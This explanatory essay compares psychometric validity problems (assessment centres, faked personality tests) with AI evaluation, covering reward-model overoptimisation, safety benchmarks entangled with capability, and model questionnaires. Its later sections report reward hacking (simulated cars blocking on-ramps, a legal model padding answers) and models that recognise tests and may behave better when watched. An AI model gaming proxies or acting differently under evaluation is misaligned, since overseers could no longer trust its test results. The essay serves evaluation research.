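The same pattern has appeared in newer kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train an assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, or list of marking criteria. The more trusted score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

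A rise in quality followed by a fall is one of four possible patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The others are steady improvement, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what looks like an immediate decline in a model trained to reason about law. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model gave wrong answers to 141 of 320 test questions that it had answered correctly before training, and only four answers had changed from wrong to right. Its answers were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

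In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the amount of human feedback limits the possible gain. If people compare M pairs of answers, they see at most 2M different answers, so the data cannot support a better choice than the best of 2M draws. By the same arithmetic as the gain formula, this limits the gain to roughly √(log M), and optimising harder cannot raise it.

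To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, then found the best n for each. With their smallest proxy and error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the peak gain by only about 40%.

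Best-of-n selection seldom seems to make answers worse when n is moderate. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing code. In three of them, picking a program at random would have worked better than picking the highest-scoring of the 32, by 8 to 17 percentage points. One of these three reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, seemingly the one whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Light-tailed scores on general questions evidently don't guarantee that a reward model will work well on code.

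Developers can catch most such cases by checking a sample of high-scoring answers for correctness and limiting n where they are poor. In the six bad combinations, limiting n this way raised accuracy by about nine points on data not used to set the limit. However, the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the quality of its top answers did, so this standard measure may be a better guide in practice than the theory suggests.

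### Does a better reward model choose less biased answers?

A validity coefficient describes only the quality someone measured. The answers a reward model scores highest may also differ from the rest in ways nobody checked, and a benchmark that ranks reward models by general quality may not reveal those differences.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 models on tests of safety, morality, ethical reasoning and social bias. One of the bias tests, StereoSet, offers two ways to continue a short passage, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. For the 24 models with published results on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, the researchers calculated how well a model's benchmark rank predicted its rank on each test. They repeated this for the 13 models built specifically as reward models. (The other 11 are assistants trained directly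 on preferences.)

| Test | Rank correlation with RewardBench, 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Neither figure for gender is statistically distinguishable from zero, so a developer who picks the top model on the benchmark has no reason to expect less gender bias. Even the results for race and religion probably reflect which language model the developers started from, because the correlation disappears among models built on language models from the same family.

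An overall bias score can also look nearly neutral because opposite biases cancel out. Skywork-8B, a highly ranked model, scored the stereotype higher in 51% of all pairs, but in 64% of those about gender and 58% of those about professions. It tended to score stereotypes about race and religion lower. Choosing the top-scoring answer would magnify a bias like the one on gender. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers contain a stereotype, that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and that an answer with the stereotype outscores one without it in 64% of pairs. The top-scoring answer will then contain the stereotype about 72% of the time.

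Cronbach and Meehl would also have asked for convergent evidence, which was weak. Another test, WinoGender, changes only the pronouns in a sentence. One model, ArmoRM-8B, showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns, yet chose the stereotype in 67% of StereoSet's gender pairs, the highest rate of the five models the researchers studied closely. Across the 16 dedicated reward models in the full set, the correlation between the sizes of the bias on the two tests was only 0.38, which could be due to chance. Rewording the prompts also changed some results considerably. "Gender bias" may be more than one construct, or these tests may measure it poorly.

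### Selecting an answer and training the assistant

Best-of-n, like hiring, selects among candidates without changing them. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant, so a coefficient measured on its old answers may not hold for its new ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law can occur through selection alone, while the causal form requires someone to intervene. For example, the longest of 16 existing answers may well be an informative one, but rewarding length in training leads to padding, and length then stops being a sign of information.

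*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with true reward under the original behaviour, and shows how badly that correlation can mislead. In one task, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated in normal traffic. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers stuck behind the blocking cars never got on.

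The same kind of failure occurred in all five tasks. In the table, higher numbers are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | What the proxy got wrong | Before training | After training on the proxy | Best result with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewarded average speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | Ignored political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
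| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Put the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | Used a small reward model in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewarded standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows the effect of penalising the trained system for straying from its original behaviour. The most successful penalties for the simulated tasks took into account the situations the system ended up in, as well as its actions. For example, giving slightly less insulin is a minor change each time, but it can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

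Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a coefficient from before training still guarantees afterwards. With both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. The guarantee weakens quickly. It also applies to best-of-n, for which χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With normally distributed scores and r at 0.5, it promises an improvement only for up to five answers, and never more than 0.14 standard deviations. The gain formula promises 0.88 for 16 answers, so most of that figure depends on assuming that score and quality keep the same straight-line relation all the way to the top. Training can take an assistant well beyond the answers on which anyone has checked this assumption.

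### Validating again during training

The natural reply is to validate the reward repeatedly. A developer trains for a while, collects human judgements of the assistant's new answers, updates the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their fitted curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh feedback for each, the final score rises by

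β × d × log k

This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances can be added together. If so, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount of quality, but it also doubles the number of human judgements needed if every round uses equally many. Fresh feedback also does not affect the regressional form, because the new reward model still makes random errors.

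Checking whether a coefficient has fallen also takes many judgements. By the standard error formula for a correlation, a developer needs about 1,000 fresh answers at each check to detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 with reasonable confidence. Twenty checks would require 20,000 judgements. At ten minutes each, roughly what the researchers in *TASTE* spent on a proposal, they would take more than 3,000 hours of expert time. Checking less often saves money, but over-optimisation may begin between checks.

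A falling correlation can also be misleading, because a trained assistant's answers may all score highly, and this range restriction alone would lower the coefficient. Developers should also compare the average quality of answers before and after each round. If quality falls while the reward rises, they should stop and return to the earlier version.

New ratings can also share the bias of the old ones, as happened in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. A developer therefore needs at least some judgements from people who have checked the facts or tried the advice, and these are the slowest and most expensive to collect.

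## Assessment centres: tests that predict performance without measuring the stated qualities

An assessment centre is a procedure in which candidates, usually for management jobs, spend a day or more on several exercises. They might take part in a group discussion, work through a tray of letters and memos within a time limit, and calm an angry customer played by an actor. Trained assessors rate each candidate after each exercise on qualities such as leadership, planning and communication. They then combine the ratings into a score for each quality and an overall score.

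Assessment centres predict job performance reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.29 in the 2022 re-estimate. They also give employers scores for leadership and planning, which are supposed to explain why a candidate will do well, but these scores mostly don't seem to measure leadership and planning.

### Two qualities, two methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the standard way to check this. Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so two tests can correlate because they share either one. To tell which, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The small example below uses invented figures, with two qualities as the traits and two exercises as the methods.

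| | Leadership, discussion | Planning, discussion | Leadership, in-tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, discussion | 0.60 | | |
| Leadership, in-tray | 0.25 | 0.15 | |
| Planning, in-tray | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The two figures of 0.25 compare the same quality in different exercises. They are the convergent evidence, and they should be well above zero. They should also be higher than the figures of 0.15, which compare ratings that share neither quality nor exercise, and they are. But they should be higher than the figures of 0.60 too, which compare different qualities in the same exercise, and they fall far short. A candidate's leadership rating in the discussion is a much better guide to her planning rating in the discussion than to her leadership rating in the in-tray exercise. (Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the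 method, needs at least three traits.)

Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often failed in this way. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. Three parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with parts of a test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate quality.

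### Exercises and qualities

In 1982 Paul Sackett and George Dreher applied this reasoning to three assessment centres and found that the ratings grouped by exercise rather than by quality. *Potential Problem*, a teaching page from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that they and later researchers found very high correlations between different qualities within one exercise and very low correlations for the same quality across exercises. It also reports that assessment centres nevertheless predict performance well in many occupations.

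Critics replied that Sackett and Dreher had used the wrong analysis and had picked unusual centres. *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* answered them with two new data sets and three that other researchers had published. In all five, the ratings reflected the exercises more than the qualities they were meant to measure.

Centres used to develop managers, rather than to choose them, might measure the stated qualities better, because the separate qualities matter more there. The evidence is mixed. *New Evidence On the Construct Validity of Diagnostic Assessment Centers* (1997) reached a more favourable conclusion about a centre of this kind. But Fleenor, in *Constructs and developmental assessment centers*, studied 102 public-sector managers and found that their ratings grouped by exercise, as usual. The ratings also lacked the expected relation to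 job performance, so a centre that fails to measure its stated qualities may also fail to predict performance.

Psychologists have two main explanations for the grouping. One is bad measurement. An assessor who has to rate ten qualities after a half-hour discussion may form one general impression and base every rating on it. *Subtopic*, a course outline that covers a 2003 study by Woehr and Arthur, reports some support for this explanation, since centres with different designs produce very different results. The study looked at seven design features, including the number of qualities and the assessors' training.

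The other explanation is that the ratings are accurate and people do behave differently in different situations. Someone may lead a discussion confidently but struggle with a pile of memos. In that case, better training for assessors will not help, because there is little consistent "leadership" for them to find. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) describes calls to abandon the qualities and instead score candidates on how well they do each task.

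The matrix doesn't show which explanation is right, since both predict high correlations within an exercise. An employer could learn more by giving each assessor only one quality to rate. With different people rating leadership and planning, the correlations within an exercise should fall if general impressions cause the problem, but stay high if behaviour really varies with the situation.

### How the overall score can still predict

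Later researchers tried to estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. The invented matrix shows how this works. If the sources are independent and simply add up, the 0.15 shared by ratings of different qualities in different exercises comes from the candidate's general level of performance. Ratings of the same quality share another 0.10, which comes from that quality, and ratings in the same exercise share another 0.45, which comes from that exercise. The remaining 0.30 is specific to the single rating and includes error.

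Now suppose that a centre has five exercises and four qualities, and averages all 20 ratings. Averaging shrinks everything except the general part, so the variance of the overall score is

0.15 + 0.10/4 + 0.45/5 + 0.30/20 = 0.28

General performance accounts for 54% of the variance in the overall score, the exercises for 32% and the four qualities together for only 9%. If general performance correlated 0.40 with success in the job, and nothing else in the ratings correlated with it, the overall score would correlate √0.54 × 0.40 = 0.29 with success. The centre would then predict success as well as real centres do, even though the qualities it claims to measure contributed nothing to the prediction.

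Averaging also improves the separate scores, though less. A leadership score averaged over five exercises has a variance of 0.40, of which 0.10, or a quarter, is specific to leadership, compared with a tenth for a single leadership rating. *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* points out that critics have focused almost entirely on single ratings, largely because the matrix requires them. It defends the qualities on other grounds, with a meta-analysis of how much ratings of them improve predictions of performance.

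Estimates from real centres have not settled the dispute. The shares depend on the statistical model used. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that researchers still disagree about which model to use and that some models often fail to produce a solution. Meriac and colleagues (2014) found that, after 30 years of research, there was still considerable disagreement about whether assessment centres can measure their stated qualities at all.

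### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A developer who reports that a new model is more honest or less biased faces the same problem as the assessor. Other tests of the same quality should give similar results, and the score should be distinguishable from the model's general capability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, includes both checks in its account of construct validity.

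Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the second check in *Safetywashing*, using the chat models of the time. They took 26 models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and medical questions, and calculated the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score. They then correlated it with scores on each safety benchmark, where higher meant safer.

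| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
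| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated 0.68 with one another on average, so the top three rows look like further capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were entangled with capability, which would let a developer present a bigger model as a safer one. They found that scores on tests of moral knowledge tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour did not. For example, more capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic.

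Two measures of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, show how a score can pick up capability. One measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, it splits into two parts:

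Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the first part of the Brier score concerns calibration. A model that always assigns its answers 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model that always assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The miscalibrated model gets the better (lower) score because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while a measure based only on the first part correlated 0.20.

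However, a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is faulty, because some kinds of safety may really improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know which problems would need separate safety research, and a problem that disappears with scale doesn't need much, even if the benchmark measures it well. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have one.

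### Do tests of the same property agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) added convergent evidence by testing whether benchmarks meant to measure the same property ranked models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by intended property, and compared the rankings. They set aside eight benchmarks that no longer distinguished between the models or had formatting problems.

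Capability benchmarks correlated with one another, but reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. Among safety benchmarks, rankings on different tests of the same quality, whether bias or refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero.

The bias tests showed almost exactly the same pattern as assessment centres. A benchmark's results for gender were more like its own results for race than like another benchmark's results for gender. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as measuring the same property did (regression weights of 0.28 and 0.14). When the researchers grouped the tests only by whether an AI judge marked them, measuring the same property no longer predicted agreement. The AI judge seems to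 have had much the same effect as an exercise in an assessment centre.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, may mostly measure reasoning. One item mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. The correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

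Desai and colleagues also regard tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) as clearly distinct, because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single quality, readiness to refuse, would also produce a strong negative correlation if the two tests scored it in opposite directions.

Valid safety tests can also agree only weakly because they measure different things. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate. "Safe" or "unbiased" may likewise cover several properties, in which case developers should report each one separately instead of looking for a single score.

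### Questionnaires given to language models

Instead of using benchmarks, some researchers have given models personality questionnaires designed for people. These are easy to run and would be very useful if the answers predicted behaviour. Some evidence suggests that they do. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites studies in which personality or value scores correlated with a model's safety.

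But models' answers to questionnaires often fail the checks in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires designed for humans to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47% of the variation between models. *ActTraitBench* (2026) notes that models often agree with contradictory statements, which can make the usual measures of a questionnaire's consistency misleading.

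*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but left its sycophancy almost unchanged.

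Questionnaires written for people might ask language models about the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about habits of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent scales, with reliabilities of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 of the models' answers to ordinary requests, and had AI judges rate all of them and 151 people rate a sample.

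People and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 with people's ratings. On guardedness, the quality people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders (−0.07). Only verbosity showed some agreement, at 0.40, which could be chance with 25 models.

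On the responsiveness scale, self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked. Contreras treats this result as suggestive because it rests on a single comparison, but it resembles the shared contamination that made OpenAI's A/B tests misleading.

Broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a particular behaviour, even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models more specific questions about their attitudes and intentions in the task itself. The models answered either in the same conversation as the task or in a different one. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and calculated a separate correlation for each model.

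| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The figures for the same conversation are about as high as those for people, except for implicit bias, where stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped answers. Broad traits predicted almost nothing. The link for sycophancy disappeared when the questions were asked in a separate conversation, so the questions had evidently influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The second column matters more to a developer, who wants to know what a model will do with users who have not just asked it about its intentions. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation there.

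### Few models, many relatives

Most of these figures are correlations across a small number of models. If two tests correlate 0.5 across 26 independent models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.74. But the models aren't independent, because developers release several sizes of one design and build new models from old ones. If 26 related models carried only as much information as ten unrelated ones, the interval would run from −0.19 to 0.86.

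Researchers can partly allow for this. Desai and colleagues calculated many of their intervals by resampling whole families of models. Contreras repeated his analysis leaving out one developer at a time, and his verbosity scale changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from a public leaderboard whose 4,576 entries had only 64 distinct architectures. An earlier study of the same leaderboard started with 3,862 models and had 591 left after removing redundant ones. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, the mix of models changes quickly, and model size affects almost every score. Human populations have no equivalent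 of model size, a known design choice that improves most abilities at once.

Kearns ran a standard factor analysis of 19 reasoning and language tasks and found one dominant factor, responsible for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "artificial general ability", but this one was closely related to the number of parameters in the model. When Kearns included model size in the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

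Including size seems to have contributed little to the improvement, since the curve without it gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns nonetheless attributes the improvement largely to size. His method also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than the main alternative, but the difference could easily be due to chance. His results still show that a general factor across models can partly measure size, and Ren and colleagues' capability score may do so too. None of Kearns's tasks concerned safety.

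A pattern across models may not hold within any one of them, even if it is estimated perfectly. People who type faster generally make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, more capable models were more sycophantic in 2024, but this does not show that making a particular model more capable would make it more sycophantic. Developers may have trained the larger models harder on people's preferences. Differences in training may also explain some of the links between personality scores and safety. Han and colleagues found that instruction training made models describe themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic. If the same training made them safer, personality and safety scores would correlate across models even if neither trait affected the other.

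Averages over models have the same limitation. The correlation between answers to honesty questions and honest behaviour averaged 0.67 in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, but it was −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who wants to know what a score means for one model should change that model and measure the effects. For example, if training the model against flattery lowers its sycophancy score in several test formats without changing its capability, that is better evidence of what the score means than a correlation across 26 other models.

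### When prediction is enough

An employer who fills the same job every year from similar applicants can use an assessment centre's overall score without knowing what it measures, as long as the employer keeps checking that high scorers do well in the job. A developer choosing between versions of a model for a familiar task can use a benchmark the same way, provided that someone compares the scores with later results on that task.

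An employer who wants to give candidates advice needs scores that do more than predict performance. A candidate whose low planning score came from one bad in-tray exercise may spend a year working on the wrong thing. Training a model on a score carries a similar risk. If a developer trains a model to do better on the bias benchmark BBQ, the model may learn to reason more carefully about ambiguous passages and remain as prejudiced as before.

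Scores can also predict less well under new conditions. In the invented assessment centre, the overall score would correlate about 0.60 with a candidate's performance if she repeated one of the five exercises, but only 0.40 with her performance in a sixth exercise she had never done, because the part of the score specific to the old exercises no longer helps. Even the 0.40 correlation depends on the sixth exercise being of the same general kind as the others. A model that has only answered questions in a chat window and then gets control of a company's email account faces a much bigger change, and its old scores could predict far less. Evidence that a safety score holds up across formats and situations would give a developer some reason to rely on it there, but a good record in chat alone would give very little.

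## Applicants who fake personality tests, and models that recognise a test

People usually know when they are being tested, and they may behave differently afterwards. This does little harm to an arithmetic test, because people can't get the right answer just by wanting to. On a personality questionnaire, however, any applicant can see that an employer would like her to agree with "I finish what I start", and she can agree even if it is untrue. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much this matters. AI developers now have a similar problem, because many language models can recognise when they are being tested.

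### Rejection, revival and new doubts

In 1965 Robert Guion and Richard Gottier reviewed 12 years of research on personality tests in hiring and found it hard to recommend the tests "with a clear conscience" for most decisions. Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007) write in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* that this view prevailed for more than 25 years.

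Two meta-analyses revived the tests in 1991, one by Barrick and Mount and the other by Tett, Jackson and Rothstein. Both teams found about the same validity as earlier reviews had, but they treated the statistically corrected figures as the meaningful ones and concluded that employers should use the tests again. The revival therefore rested partly on the same general kind of correction that Sackett and colleagues questioned in 2022. By 1995 some psychologists were calling the controversy "no longer pertinent".

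Five former editors of the field's two main journals reopened the debate over personality testing at a conference in 2004. Together they had reviewed more than 7,000 manuscripts, and none of them specialised in personality testing. Most of them saw serious problems with using personality questionnaires to choose employees. They thought that employers could not prevent faking, but that the bigger problem was how poorly the tests predicted performance. They still expected personality to matter at work, and wanted researchers to find ways of measuring it that don't rely on applicants' descriptions of themselves.

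The editors published their discussion in *Personnel Psychology* in 2007, and other psychologists defended the tests in the same journal that year. The defenders argued that averages across all jobs hide stronger results for traits chosen to suit a particular job, much as temperament had predicted soldiers' discipline better than it predicted their technical skill.

### What faking changes

Michael Campion, one of the five editors, found 112 articles on faking that had appeared by May 2002.

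| Question | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Can people distort their scores? | 39 | Nearly all found that they can |
| Do real applicants do it? | 14 | 7 found that they do, 4 found less than expected, 3 found similar scores for applicants and others |
| Does faking affect validity? | 18 | 8 found that it does, 10 that it doesn't |
| Can testers detect it? | 33 | 12 had some success, 7 had none, 14 proposed methods |
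| Can testers reduce it? | 10 | 3 had some success, 2 had mixed results, 2 had little or none, 3 gave advice |

A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and it doesn't show how far applicants inflate their scores. But Campion noted that people told to fake by researchers raised their scores much more than real applicants do, so most applicants apparently inflate their scores less than they could.

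Some studies found that faking left validity unchanged but altered who was hired. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that conscientiousness scores correlate 0.20 with job performance when everyone answers honestly. Then half the applicants, no more or less conscientious than the rest, raise their scores by one standard deviation. This widens the spread of scores, and the correlation falls to

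0.20 / √1.25 = 0.18

An ordinary validation study could not detect such a small change. But if the employer hires the top 10%, about 87% of the people hired will be fakers, and an honest applicant's chance of being hired falls from 10% to under 3%. The average hire's performance drops only from 0.35 to 0.32 standard deviations above the average applicant's, so the harm falls almost entirely on honest applicants. If the employer hires the top half, 69% of the people hired will be fakers. This fits the research that Morgeson and colleagues cite, which found that faking matters more when employers hire fewer people and take them strictly from the top.

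A developer runs a similar risk by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on a safety test. If some versions recognise the test and behave better because of it, the top-scoring version will probably be one of them, even if the scores still predict behaviour fairly well across all the versions.

Psychologists have tried three main remedies for faking. The first is a lie scale, a set of questions about failings that almost everyone has, such as having once been late. Denying these failings is treated as a sign of faking. The second is to warn applicants that the employer can detect false answers or will check them. The third is to use forced-choice questions, in which applicants choose between statements that look equally attractive. Campion concluded that no technique solved the problem adequately. Adjusting an applicant's other scores based on the lie scale does not remove deliberate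 distortion.

Another of the editors, Robert Dipboye, suspected that outright lying explains little of the tests' low validity. To lie on a questionnaire, a person has to know herself well, understand the question as its author meant it, and then deliberately answer falsely. Many people misjudge themselves or read "often" differently from the test's author. Likewise, in Contreras's study, language models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings of their behaviour, but this doesn't show that the models were lying.

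### Typical and maximum performance

An employer mostly wants to know how someone works day to day, while a test shows what the person can do by trying hard. Psychologists call these typical and maximum performance. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared the two among supermarket cashiers. Electronic scanners recorded how quickly each cashier worked during normal shifts. The cashiers also checked out a standard set of goods as fast as they could, knowing that someone was timing them. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so the timed test was a poor guide to who worked fastest during normal shifts.

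Sackett and his colleagues argued that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort. A typical safety test of a language model is short, and training has already pushed the model to score well. If the model also recognises the test, the conditions resemble those of the timed checkout, and its good conduct may not last through a long, ordinary working session.

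### How often models recognise a test

AI researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions a possible test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of a new model, gives rates of evaluation awareness that vary widely between settings. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, with another AI system simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. When Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra in scenarios designed to reveal deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1% at one high reasoning setting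 and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Other developers and testers have reached similar conclusions. Anthropic withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios, which included blackmail and attempted murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Test awareness also seems to be rising. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness at significantly higher rates than earlier models.

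These counts are minimum figures, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, as Anthropic noted of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. In every model, a simple formula applied to this activity could distinguish tests from other material. Given one example of each, the best formulas scored the test higher more than 70% of the time. The activity therefore contains information that separates tests from other material, but the formulas may partly be detecting the writing style of tests.

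Researchers can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, and frontier models answer with accuracy well above chance. This measures their maximum performance at recognition. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not check for one while it is fixing a program.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is. The second measure is probably more useful to developers, because they can rewrite a test that is too easy to recognise.

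### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may behave just as it would have if it hadn't. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition and keep the rest of the test the same. One method is steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with a particular idea.

Studies differ on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was in a test. The model was then more likely to misbehave in some scenarios built to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises other experiments. In one, the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour depended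 on the model. In another, inserting or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models.

The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues that checked the method. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then steered it during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. Steering therefore revealed hidden behaviour in at least one case where the researchers knew the right answer.

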